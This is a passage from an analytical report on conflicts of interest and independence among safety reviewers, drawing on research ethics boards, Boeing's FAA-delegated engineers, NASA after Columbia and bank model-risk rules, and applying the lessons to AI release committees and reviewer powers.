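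Christine Vogeli, Greg Koski and Campbell also surveyed board chairs in 2005 and published the results in 2009. They wrote to boards at the 100 medical schools and 15 independent hospitals that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health, and 107 chairs replied. Only 70 of them (66%) said that voting members had to disclose their ties to industry. Where a conflict had come up in the past year, 31% of chairs said the whole board had decided how to handle it, 27% said the chair had, 16% said a group outside the board had, and 13% said the member with the conflict had.

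All 47 chairs who had dealt with a conflict in the past year said that no conflicted member had voted, which is hard to reconcile with what members at the same group of institutions reported. Vogeli told Relias Media that boards think they know about their members' relationships but don't. Both surveys were anonymous, so nobody can match a member's answers with those of the chair. Some conflicted members may have voted on boards whose chairs had never noticed a conflict, which would support Vogeli's view.

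### What had changed by 2014

Campbell and colleagues repeated the members' survey in 2014 with a random sample of 1,016 members at 115 institutions. The response rate was 68.5%, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site. Their comparison covers 439 members from 2005 and 493 from 2014. The main results appear in a press release, *Study suggests progress in reporting, management of IRB conflicts of interest* (2015):

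| Share of members who... | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| had any tie to industry | 37.2% | 32.1% (not a significant change) |
| served on a company's speakers' bureau | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| said their board had a formal written definition of a conflict | 45.6% | 63.1% |
| always disclosed their ties (members with conflicts only) | 54.9% | 80% |
| thought another member had failed to disclose properly | 10.8% | 6.7% |
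| thought another member had presented a study in a biased way because of industry ties | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a study that was not ready | 18.6% | 10% |
| voted on a study despite a conflict (members with conflicts only) | 35.2% | 24.9% (not a significant change) |

Boards had more rules, and members disclosed more and saw less bias on their boards. The share of members with industry ties hardly changed, although far fewer gave talks on behalf of companies.

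The last row shows that voting despite a conflict fell by ten percentage points. The drop was not significant, meaning the survey could not rule out chance, but the question applies to such a small group that a real improvement of that size could easily go undetected. Nine years after the first survey, about a quarter of conflicted members were still voting. Campbell suggested some mundane reasons in *IRBs have improved polices regarding COIs, but some problems remain* (2015): some members may not have known the rules, and a board's need for a quorum may have played a part. Nearly a third of members did not know whether their board had a conflict-of-interest policy.

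These surveys recorded members' ties and what members thought of each other, but nobody measured wrong decisions or checked whether the studies that conflicted members voted for were more dangerous. Campbell said that finding out "would require a different methodology", which would start with studies that had gone wrong and trace whether a relationship had affected the review. In the first survey, 85.5% of members believed that industry ties did not affect decisions inappropriately. This is weak reassurance, because members may not notice their own bias, just as the forensic experts in the previous section probably did not notice theirs.

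The figures could be too low or too high. Members may be reluctant to admit to voting improperly even in an anonymous survey, as 2 Minute Medicine points out. But the count of conflicts also includes members with ties to a sponsor's competitor, who might be harder on the study than anyone else. The surveys are good evidence that boards enforced their conflict rules poorly, but they are not evidence that the ties led boards to approve unsafe research.

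### Colleagues, bosses and grants

A disclosure form can list shares and consulting fees but usually misses friendships. For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of research ethics boards at 34 US institutions for about two hours each. One co-chair described how friendly the men on her board became when an investigator came in to explain his study: "it was like a locker room." She wondered whether a regional board with no personal relationships with investigators would be stricter, and how far being colleagues affected her board's ability to protect research subjects.

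Some board members review people who have power over their careers. One board included a resident, a doctor still in training, who reviewed his own department's proposals and told its senior doctors about the problems he found. The board warned him that the department might resent this and said he could recuse himself from the discussion and vote, but he felt comfortable and continued. His independence came from his character, and a more anxious resident might have kept quiet.

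The institution has interests too. Klitzman describes "indirect financial" conflicts, in which the money goes to a member's colleagues or employer. One interviewee said that drug companies "will throw more research at you" if a board has a record of quick approvals. At another institution, researchers wanted to use employees' health records to find out whether low-paid staff had the same access to care as high-paid staff. The administration blocked the study over confidentiality. The interviewee pointed out that the answer could also have embarrassed the university.

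That last conflict led to a refusal. Members may also want to delay a rival's study. Klitzman doubts that the favours and grudges cancel out across a board's work, because any one board may lean one way at a given time. Even if they did cancel out on average, the board would still approve some bad studies and block some good ones.

Interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Klitzman did not observe meetings or read board records, and leaders at almost half of the boards he approached did not take part. He does establish that boards handled personal ties informally and often let members decide for themselves whether to step aside.

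### Members from outside the institution

Every US board must include at least one outsider, partly because outsiders have no colleagues to please. Research suggests that these members affect what boards discuss but rarely lead a review.

Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, recorded 17 board meetings and interviewed 15 outside members and 152 other members and staff. Outside members seldom served as the primary reviewer, who leads the board's examination of a proposal, and were hesitant about the role. This limits their influence. At eight large medical centres, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues found that chairs and primary reviewers contributed substantially to discussions, while other members contributed little. But when outside members had no assigned role, they took a markedly greater part. They concentrated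 on what the consent form told volunteers, an important protection that scientists are badly placed to judge.

Outsiders on institutional review boards often find the job uncomfortable. Klitzman, in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, cites Sengupta and Lo's survey of 32 members who were non-scientists or came from outside. Of these members, 88% had at times felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists on their boards, and 78% wanted more education for the role. Some chairs compensate. One told Klitzman that his board gives extra weight to its outside members' opinions and postpones a study if its consent form is unclear.

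Some of the outside members had ties to their boards or to the research they reviewed. One woman had been her board's administrator and then its chair before staying on as a "community member". By then she was office manager at a small research company whose studies the board reviewed. Boards tended to find such members by word of mouth, which favours people the insiders already know.

None of this work measured whether outside members changed a board's verdicts. A single outsider has one vote, and in some surveys the average board had 15 or more members. A lone outsider on an AI release committee would likely be in a similar position, and would also have to judge mostly technical evidence. Several outsiders with time to study the evidence and an adviser of their own would probably do better, though nobody has tested this on ethics boards.

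### When disclosure makes advice worse

Many institutions respond to a conflict of interest by asking people to disclose it, hoping that listeners will then discount what they hear. Experiments since 2005 have cast doubt on this. In one, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers advised other volunteers on the value of a jar of coins. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the adviser earned more if the guess was too high. When advisers disclosed how they were paid, they inflated their advice more, and the guessers did not discount it enough.

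Cain and colleagues propose two explanations. An adviser who has given a warning may feel morally free to exaggerate, because the listener now knows to be careful. The adviser may also expect the listener to discount the advice, and raise the figure to compensate.

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, reproduced the effect with 97 pairs of people. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew that 409 were filled in, while the people they advised saw only nine of the dots. An adviser earned $5 if the other person's estimate was too high and $10 if it was too high by at least 100. Advisers' recommendations were 29 dots too high on average when this incentive was not disclosed and 92 too high when it was. People who received the disclosure trusted their advisers less, but their own estimates were still 100 dots too high on average, compared with 14 dots without disclosure.

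The result changed when advisers could avoid the conflict. In a second experiment, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose between the conflicted pay scheme and one that rewarded an accurate estimate. Disclosure reduced the share who took the conflicted scheme from 63% to 33%. It also reduced the average exaggeration from 62 dots to 8 and raised the share of accurate estimates from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, the share taking the conflicted scheme fell from 39% to 16%. So disclosure seems to work mainly by discouraging people from accepting ties they are free to refuse.

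Other researchers have found that disclosure can reduce bias even when the conflict is unavoidable, if advisers have a reputation to protect or listeners can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020) review these experiments in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and argue that they made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot, because advisers knew the narrow range in which the true answer lay and many gave figures outside it. In ordinary professional life the right answer is uncertain, and a biased adviser can sincerely believe the advice. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the argument is convincing for AI releases, where nobody knows the true risk and a lenient reading of the evidence can rarely be proved a lie.

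There is also some doubt about how much the people who receive the advice lose. In 2019, Sah successfully replicated a later set of these experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), but like the original researchers she found little or no effect on recipients' estimates. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. According to a research review in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs, but a 2012 federal law had little effect on drug companies' average payments to prescribers and led to larger payments to fewer doctors.

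### Recusal, and the experts it removes

On a committee, disclosure has the further weakness that colleagues can discount a conflicted member's arguments but not their vote.

Suppose a committee of five needs three votes to approve a release. The release is dangerous, and each impartial member has a 40% chance of wrongly voting for it, independently of the others. Five impartial members would approve it 32% of the time. If one of the five owns shares and always votes yes, the chance rises to 52%. Disclosing the shares helps only if it makes the other four more careful. If the shareholder is recused and approval still takes three votes, the chance falls to 18%, which is lower than with five impartial members because the absence has the same effect as a vote against. A company that finds this too strict can appoint an impartial substitute, which brings the chance back to 32%.

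Recusal works only if the member is absent. Some boards in Klitzman's study let conflicted members join the discussion and then abstain, and he notes that a person who stays in the room can sway colleagues just by watching them. Under the University of North Carolina's stricter *Office of Human Research Ethics SOP 2102*, a conflicted member may provide information on request but must leave the room for the deliberations and the vote.

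Many policies also require recusal too late. *Conflicts of Interest in Research*, an analysis of policies at 121 US medical schools, found that most boards explicitly barred conflicted members from the discussion and the vote, but few barred them from serving as a study's reviewer. Since primary reviewers do much of the talking, a board could follow its recusal policy fully and still rely on a conflicted member's account of the study.

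The usual objection to strict recusal is that the people who understand a subject best tend to have ties to it. One chair told Klitzman about a cardiologist who could not review the companies' studies because he consulted for all of them, which left nobody on the committee with his expertise. "In some ways, it's better to have someone involved who knows the field," the chair said. This is a serious problem in AI because many of the people who understand a frontier model work for the company that built it.

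A committee can use someone's knowledge without giving them a vote. Courts do this with expert witnesses, who inform a decision that a judge or jury makes. One board in Klitzman's study had a member whose research group wanted to expose healthy volunteers to a drug. The research had looked "a little crazy" on paper, and the board found his explanation of the reasoning behind it helpful, but it was still tough on the group's proposals.

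A witness can still slant the facts, and the experiments on disclosure suggest that listeners will not correct for this properly. A committee can protect itself somewhat by putting specific questions in writing and asking a second expert with different ties. This takes time, so it suits a release committee much better than someone who approves an AI agent's actions one by one.

### Shares and future jobs at AI companies

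AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, so an employee who reviews a release may stand to gain or lose a lot of money from the decision. The shares also give the reviewer some reason for caution, since an accident would lower their price. Suppose a reviewer owns $1 million of shares, that delaying the release would lower their value by 1%, and that a serious accident would lower it by 20%. Refusing then costs the reviewer $10,000. Approving has an expected cost of $200,000 multiplied by the chance of an accident, so the reviewer is better off financially by approving whenever that chance is below 5%.

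A 4% chance of a serious accident might be acceptable to shareholders but not to the public, because the share price reflects only the part of the harm that the company pays for. The problem is worse if a reviewer can sell their shares soon after the launch, because they benefit from the release and may avoid most of the loss if something goes wrong a year later.

Ordinary recusal would not work well here, because excluding every shareholder could leave a staff committee with no members. The company could instead pay reviewers in cash, or have them exchange their shares for a broad investment fund when they take the job. Colleagues who are not reviewers could keep their shares and appear as witnesses. Reviewers would need fair compensation for the shares they gave up, or the best-qualified people would avoid the work.

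Board directors are an easier case. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that only a minority of its board could hold financial stakes in the new business. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the non-profit's mission. Because most directors could not hold a stake, recusals could not leave the board without voters. These rules did not cover staff who held a stake and reviewed models.

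Sah and Loewenstein's results suggest that disclosure would also work better for directors than for staff. A prospective director can turn down shares, and having to publish their holdings gives them a reason to. An employee whose pay includes shares has much less choice, which is closer to the situation in which disclosure backfired.

Disclosure forms are unlikely to capture an outside evaluator's hope of working for the company. One interviewee told Klitzman that surgeons often see no conflict in developing equipment they might eventually sell, because they are not yet getting any money from it. A hope of being hired is even vaguer, since the evaluator may have had no contact with the company about a job and may simply know that it pays well and that a reputation for being difficult would not help them get hired.

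A cooling-off period bars reviewers from joining a company for some time after they assess it, whether or not they admit to such hopes. Financial auditing has a similar rule. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked for that firm and took part in the company's audit during the previous year. An equivalent for AI could bar an evaluation organisation from assessing a company for a year after a member of its staff who had evaluated that company's models left for a senior job there. The organisation would then have a reason to write a cooling-off period into its staff's contracts.

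A one-year bar on evaluators joining the companies they review would weaken the incentive to favour a future employer but not remove it, since a patient evaluator could wait a year. A much longer bar would shrink an already small pool of qualified people, because many would not give up the chance to work at the leading companies. Someone who writes the final judgement on a model's safety has far more to offer a future employer than a technician who runs standard tests, so it would make sense to reserve the longest bars for those who make that judgement.

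## Whom the reviewer reports to

A reviewer with no shares in the company and no friends on the project still has a manager. That manager and more senior ones can influence the reviewer's decisions without giving an improper order.

Appraisal is the most direct way for a manager to influence a reviewer. A manager who answers for a launch date will see each refusal as a delay, and may sincerely rate the reviewer as slow or difficult. Nobody has to punish a particular refusal, so the reviewer has no act of retaliation to complain about. Promotion works more slowly. A reviewer who hopes to move into product management has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who run it. Appraisal and promotion both raise C, what the reviewer personally stands to lose by refusing. Budgets affect whole teams, because a director who pays for safety tests can buy fewer of them.

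Managers also decide which concerns to pass upward, so a reviewer's objection may never reach anyone who can act on it. If a concern has to go through three managers, and each passes on 70% of what they hear, only about a third of concerns (0.7³ = 34%) get through. Some filtering is sensible because senior people have limited time, but a manager whose own project is at stake is a poor judge of what to leave out.

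### Boeing's delegated certification staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of every US-built airliner, and it has long delegated much of the checking to engineers who work for the manufacturers. Under the older system the FAA appointed these engineers individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which let large manufacturers appoint and manage the engineers themselves.

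Boeing eventually had about 1,500 of these representatives, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them, according to the *Final Committee Report* that the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority published in 2020. The representatives legally acted for the FAA when they approved a design or witnessed a test, but Boeing paid and supervised them and placed managers and advisers between them and the agency. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

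In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the representatives, and more than 520 took part. Of those, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, four-fifths of them more than once. Some 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later stressed to Congress that 97% understood the process for reporting pressure, but people can understand the process and still think it unwise to use it. The survey did not measure how often representatives gave in to pressure. Perhaps two-thirds of the representatives did not take part, and they may have felt more or less pressure than those who did.

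### What the FAA did not hear about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of data from a single faulty sensor. The House Transportation Committee found several occasions on which Boeing's representatives knew something important about the aircraft that the FAA did not.

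In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated MCAS activations, a representative questioned whether pilots could cope with them. Boeing reviewed the concern, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Nobody told the FAA. Several representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had found the situation "catastrophic". This cast doubt on Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots would react, but the representatives did not pass it on because no rule required them to.

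These cases are better evidence that Boeing filtered out concerns than that its representatives were afraid to raise them. The committee did not show that any of these representatives kept quiet to protect their pay, and in some cases they raised the problem inside Boeing, where colleagues explained it away. A guaranteed salary might not have changed what they did, and a direct route to the regulator would probably have helped more. An international review commissioned by the FAA found that Boeing's procedures let representatives contact the agency only about narrow technical questions.

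The reviewers would still have faced some pressure if the regulator had employed them. When the FAA surveyed its own safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in its aircraft certification service said outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, so the true share could be quite different.

### A law against interference and a new organisation chart

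Before the crashes, the FAA tried to deal with the problem through a 2015 settlement that required the two most senior people in Boeing's delegated unit to stop advocating for the company. According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, a later settlement of $1.21 million covered allegations that Boeing had set up the unit improperly and put undue pressure on its members. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the unit's structure still did not ensure that its staff were "adequately independent", according to HSToday.

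By then Congress had passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The law bars supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with delegated staff, and the FAA can fine them for it. Interference means "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats or harassment, or giving a unit member other duties that conflict with the delegated work. An inspector could recognise a threat fairly easily but would find it much harder to fit a run of mediocre appraisals into that definition.

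Boeing changed the reporting line in 2021, when it separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and the business divisions. The 2020 law had also ordered an expert panel to examine the company, and its findings appeared in 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. After more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, the panel concluded that the new structure had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the ranking that determines who is furloughed first.

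Some engineers had changed supervisor only "on paper". They still reported to their old supervisor and had little or no contact with the new one. Boeing's written procedures also still described the old structure. The supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career took part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. Some unit members told the panel that their leaders had begun to treat them differently, or had given them assignments they had not asked for.

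Boeing gave the panel no measures of whether the reforms had worked, so the panel had to rely heavily on interviews. The improvement therefore appears to be real, but its size is unknown. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

A year later, FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for a range of violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one, an employee outside the delegated unit pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply. This happened about two years after the reorganisation. A new supervisor inside the unit does little to stop pressure from employees outside it.

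Changing whom a reviewer reports to also helps only if someone more senior wants to hear refusals. The FAA panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of Boeing executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

### NASA after the Columbia accident

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA went further than Boeing and changed who pays its reviewers. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers who suspected damage tried to get images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests.

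The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA's organisation and culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam that struck the shuttle had. Safety staff attended the meetings where managers discussed the strike, but the board described them as passive. The shuttle programme paid for most of the safety work on the shuttle, so the people under review decided how much review to fund. The board thought this dependence weakened the safety organisations as independent advisers.

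The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a separate technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive one. Headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set up a first version in 2005 and replaced it a year later with the arrangement it has largely kept. Engineering, safety and medical authorities can now each report to headquarters without going through the programme manager, and their funding comes from outside the programme. A project's chief engineer works with the project team every day but answers to the engineering organisation.

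An early test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because they thought foam might again come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the flight went safely. The two officials said they could accept his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. But they had refused openly, at the highest level and despite the launch schedule, which safety staff had not managed to do in 2003. Because of their independence, Griffin knew their objections when he made the decision and was accountable for overruling them.

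The shuttle's later safety record is weaker evidence for the technical authority than it looks. The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. But it had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a 67% chance of 22 safe flights even if NASA had changed nothing. NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun to inspect the shuttle in orbit, so the record can't be attributed to the technical authority alone.

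The arrangement also depends on leaders continuing to support it. In the Voyager Declaration, an open letter published in July 2025, current and former NASA employees objected to changing the technical authority for reasons other than safety and warned of a growing culture of silence. The letter is evidence of what some staff feared, but it does not establish that safety reviews had become worse.

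### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have a similar problem with the statistical models they use to set prices, approve loans and estimate losses, because the people who build a model or trade on it usually want it approved. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed.

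The regulators said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives when they are separate from the model's developers and when their pay rewards good criticism. Competence means enough technical skill to find the model's flaws. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. A challenger who lacks any of the three does not meet this standard.

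In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's model reviewers approved a new way of estimating how much one of the bank's trading units could lose. The new model roughly halved the estimate, and the unit went on to lose about $6 billion. The bank's own task force reported in 2013 that the reviewers had been under pressure to finish quickly and may have become more willing to overlook flaws as a result. They seem to have felt the traders' impatience even though they did not work for the trading unit.

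On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps effective challenge but omits the passage on pay. Effective challenge now calls for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The regulators also wrote that the quality of validation, the formal check that a model works, depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

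ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, a guide for bankers, interprets this as a move away from judging independence by organisation charts. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2011 guidance already said that separate reporting lines can support independence but that examiners should judge it by actions and outcomes. Given Boeing's changes "on paper", judging independence this way is sensible. But an examiner who can check a reporting line in an afternoon may need weeks to judge whether a review was rigorous.

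The new guidance also has less force. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and left generative and agentic AI out of its scope because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a planned request for information on how banks use such systems. For now, a bank that wants effective challenge for its AI agents has to adapt the idea on its own.

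### An ethics board inside the university it reviews

A case at the University of Minnesota shows what can happen when a reviewer and the people under review answer to the same leaders. In late 2003 Dan Markingson, a young man with psychosis, joined a trial there comparing three antipsychotic drugs. AstraZeneca, which made one of the drugs, paid for the trial. A court had ordered Markingson to follow his treatment plan or risk confinement in hospital, which raises doubts about how freely he could consent. His psychiatrist also ran the trial at the university. His mother, Mary Weiss, warned repeatedly that he was getting worse, and in May 2004 he killed himself.

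The university's ethics board had approved the trial and was responsible for monitoring it. The board's office belonged to the part of the university that promotes research, under the vice president for research. For about a decade the university's leaders answered critics by saying that earlier inquiries had found no fault.

Two reviews in 2015 contradicted this account. The university had commissioned outside experts to examine its current protections for research subjects, and they found serious weaknesses in the ethics board's work and a climate of fear in the psychiatry department. Minnesota's legislative auditor, who answers to the state legislature, then examined the Markingson case itself. He found serious ethical problems and numerous conflicts of interest, and said university leaders had made misleading statements about the earlier inquiries. The university suspended enrolment in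 its psychiatric drug trials.

The auditor could not establish whether the trial had contributed to Markingson's death. One case also cannot prove that the board was weak because it was part of the university. Many boards are part of the university whose research they review, and too little time or psychiatric expertise could also explain a poor review. The case is stronger evidence about the effect of this arrangement afterwards, when criticising the board's work meant criticising the university, whose leaders had a reputation to defend. It took an auditor with a different employer to say publicly how badly those leaders had handled the case.

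### Lines of defence at AI companies

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management into three "lines of defence", and the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett has proposed that AI developers do the same. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), the first line is the research and product teams, which build the systems and are responsible for the risks. The second is the safety, risk and compliance teams, which advise and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board of directors.

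An internal auditor can criticise the chief executive's decisions only if the chief executive does not control the auditor's job. Under the usual professional standards, the board therefore approves the appointment, pay and removal of the head of internal audit. In a separate 2023 paper on internal audit at frontier AI developers, Schuett argues that such a team could tell directors about weak risk management that executives had missed or chosen not to mention. He acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well the three-lines model works. Many banks that failed in the 2008 financial crisis had a version of it.

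Internal audit would also do little to help someone who is deciding whether to approve a release, because auditors usually examine a process after the fact, perhaps once a year. The people who review releases and monitor AI agents mostly belong to the second line, and they answer to executives who also want the product to succeed. If those executives write the appraisals, even an excellent internal audit team may only document the resulting leniency a year later.

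The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses a similar division. Companies can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most advanced models, signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about severe risks. Assurance means checking that the company's risk management is adequate and reporting the result to the board or another suitable independent body. The code suggests giving this job to a head of internal audit. Signatories also agree to give risk staff enough resources, and enough independence to assess risks without bias. These commitments go further than Article 14 of the AI Act, but a company still has wide discretion over who manages its release reviewers and sets their pay.

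AI companies mainly publish information about reporting lines for senior people. Under the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, company leadership appointed the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would become its Responsible Scaling Officer, overseeing its policy on severe risks. Google DeepMind has named its chief operating officer as a co-chair of its Responsibility and Safety Council. Such people have plenty of influence and, in Kaplan's case, deep technical knowledge. Their weak point on the bank regulators' 2011 test is incentives, because they also share responsibility for the company's success.

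An outsider can't learn from any of these descriptions who appraises the engineer watching an agent's logs, or whether that engineer can take a concern past a manager who dismisses it. To address the second problem, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company record each important decision before acting on it, including who challenged it and whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would see a summary without the challengers' names. The proposal is untested, and a manager could still discourage people from making challenges. But a manager would find it much harder to suppress a challenge once someone had made it, which is roughly what happened to the concerns about MCAS.

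### What distance from the product team costs

The main argument against moving reviewers away from the product team is that they will know less and have less influence. Reviewers who sit with the developers hear about problems early, often in conversation, and can get a design changed before a refusal is needed. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which tends to go to whoever has the information. A reviewer who knows only what the product team chooses to pass on may have formal authority but little real authority.

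There is some evidence for this at Boeing, where a rule meant to protect reviewers from pressure apparently made some ordinary technical conversations feel risky. The FAA panel found that unit members and other engineers had become hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, and that some people saw contentious discussions as interference. The panel thought the lack of open exchange during design might be hampering the engineering.

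Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a reviewer inside the product team learns of 90% of serious problems but, under pressure from the team's manager, acts on only half of them, and so stops 45%. A distant reviewer who learns of half the problems and acts on 90% of them also stops 45%. If the distant reviewer gains direct access to test results and logs, and so learns of 70% of the problems, that reviewer stops 63%. If the reviewer inside the team instead reports to a manager outside it, and then acts on 80% of the problems they learn of, that reviewer stops 72%.

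Slightly different figures could easily favour the distant reviewer. But these figures suggest that a reviewer can have both knowledge and independence, because where a reviewer works and who judges the reviewer's work are separate decisions. NASA's project engineers already have both. At an AI company, this could mean that a reviewer attends the product team's meetings and reads its data, while a safety organisation with its own budget handles the reviewer's appraisal, pay and promotion. The safety organisation would need someone senior enough to win arguments with the head of product, because otherwise its reviewers would be independent but have no influence.

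Friendship with the developers would still be a problem. Rotating reviewers between teams every year or two would help, though some knowledge would be lost. The arrangement also has to exist in practice. A board could check this by asking reviewers to name the person who wrote their last appraisal, because at Boeing the organisation chart would have been wrong about this for some of them.

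## What a refusal does and who can overrule it

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety were independent enough to openly refuse a shuttle launch, but the administrator could still overrule them. The effect of a refusal depends on who must act next for the work to go ahead, and on what happens if that person does nothing.

### Four powers a reviewer can have

A reviewer with the power to advise gives an opinion, and someone else decides. A reviewer with the power to delay can hold up an action for a fixed time, and one with a veto can block it for as long as they withhold approval. A reviewer with the power to stop can halt something already running, such as a clinical trial or an AI agent halfway through a task.

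| Power | Who must act after a refusal | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The decision-maker, who can accept or ignore the advice | The original plan goes ahead |
| Delay | The reviewer, or someone with more power, before time runs out | The action goes ahead late |
| Veto | The person who proposed the action, by changing the plan | The action never happens |
| Stop | Whoever has the authority to order a restart | The action stays stopped |

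The last column matters a great deal in a busy organisation, where people often do nothing. A company that wants to test a new drug on Americans must apply to the FDA, and can start after 30 days unless the agency objects, even if no official has opened the file. But the trial also needs an ethics board's approval, so it cannot start if the board never reviews it.

With a stop, unlike a veto, the agent keeps running until someone notices a problem. If the team running the job can restart it within the hour, the reviewer has only delayed it.

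### A veto that works in one direction

US rules for federally supported research give ethics boards a veto that their own institutions cannot overrule. Under section 46.112 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Review by Institution*, university or hospital officials may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't. The FDA has almost the same rule for the research it regulates, according to *Review by institution* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

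Because of this rule, a professor whose study the board has refused gains nothing by complaining to the dean. The dean can truthfully reply that the law doesn't let him or her approve the study, so the rule protects the dean from lobbying too. Board members also know that a refusal will hold. Someone who can only advise has a good reason to keep quiet, because objecting may annoy powerful colleagues and the study may still go ahead.

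Suppose, for illustration, that a board wrongly approves 20% of dangerous studies and that officials, judging independently, wrongly approve 50%. If officials have the final say in both directions, half the dangerous studies go ahead, the same share as with no board. Under the one-way rule, a study needs both approvals, so only 10% of the dangerous ones go ahead. But the rule also blocks more good studies. If the board wrongly refuses 10% of them and officials wrongly refuse 5%, the share that goes ahead falls from 95% to 85.5%.

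The rule leaves other ways around a refusal. Officials who cannot overrule a board can still press its members before they vote, or decline to reappoint them. A sponsor may also be able to try another board. In 2002 the FDA considered requiring sponsors and investigators to tell a board about earlier reviews by other boards, but it dropped the idea in 2006 because it did not think the practice was a big enough problem to justify a rule.

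### How often ethics boards refuse

Boards rarely use their veto. *Research Involving Human Subjects* (Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum, 1978), which reported a large survey of US boards, found that they rejected fewer than 1% of proposals but asked for changes or more information in over half. These figures are nearly 50 years old, and boards have since become much more bureaucratic.

Green, Lowery and colleagues sought approval for the same observational study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and reported the results in *Impact of IRB Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). One site rejected the study as too risky, and another exempted it from review. About 76% of sites made the researchers resubmit at least once, but only 12% required any change of substance or procedure. Most resubmissions were about the wording of the consent form.

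A low rejection rate could mean that the board serves the researchers it is supposed to check. It could equally mean that researchers don't propose what they know the board will refuse, or that they fix or abandon weak studies when the board sends them back. Suppose two boards each receive 100 proposals and reject one. The first received a single dangerous proposal and caught it, while the second received 20 and missed 19. Because their rejection rates are the same, only someone who knew which proposals were dangerous could tell the boards apart. Outsiders usually don't know this because, as the GAO found, nobody has a validated measure of how well boards protect people.

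The Veterans Affairs study suggests that counting requests for changes would not help much either, because a board can demand many edits without making anyone safer. Better evidence would be how often a board's changes reduced a risk, and whether it has ever refused something its institution badly wanted. The same questions apply to an AI release committee that has approved every model so far.

### Committees that watch a trial while it runs

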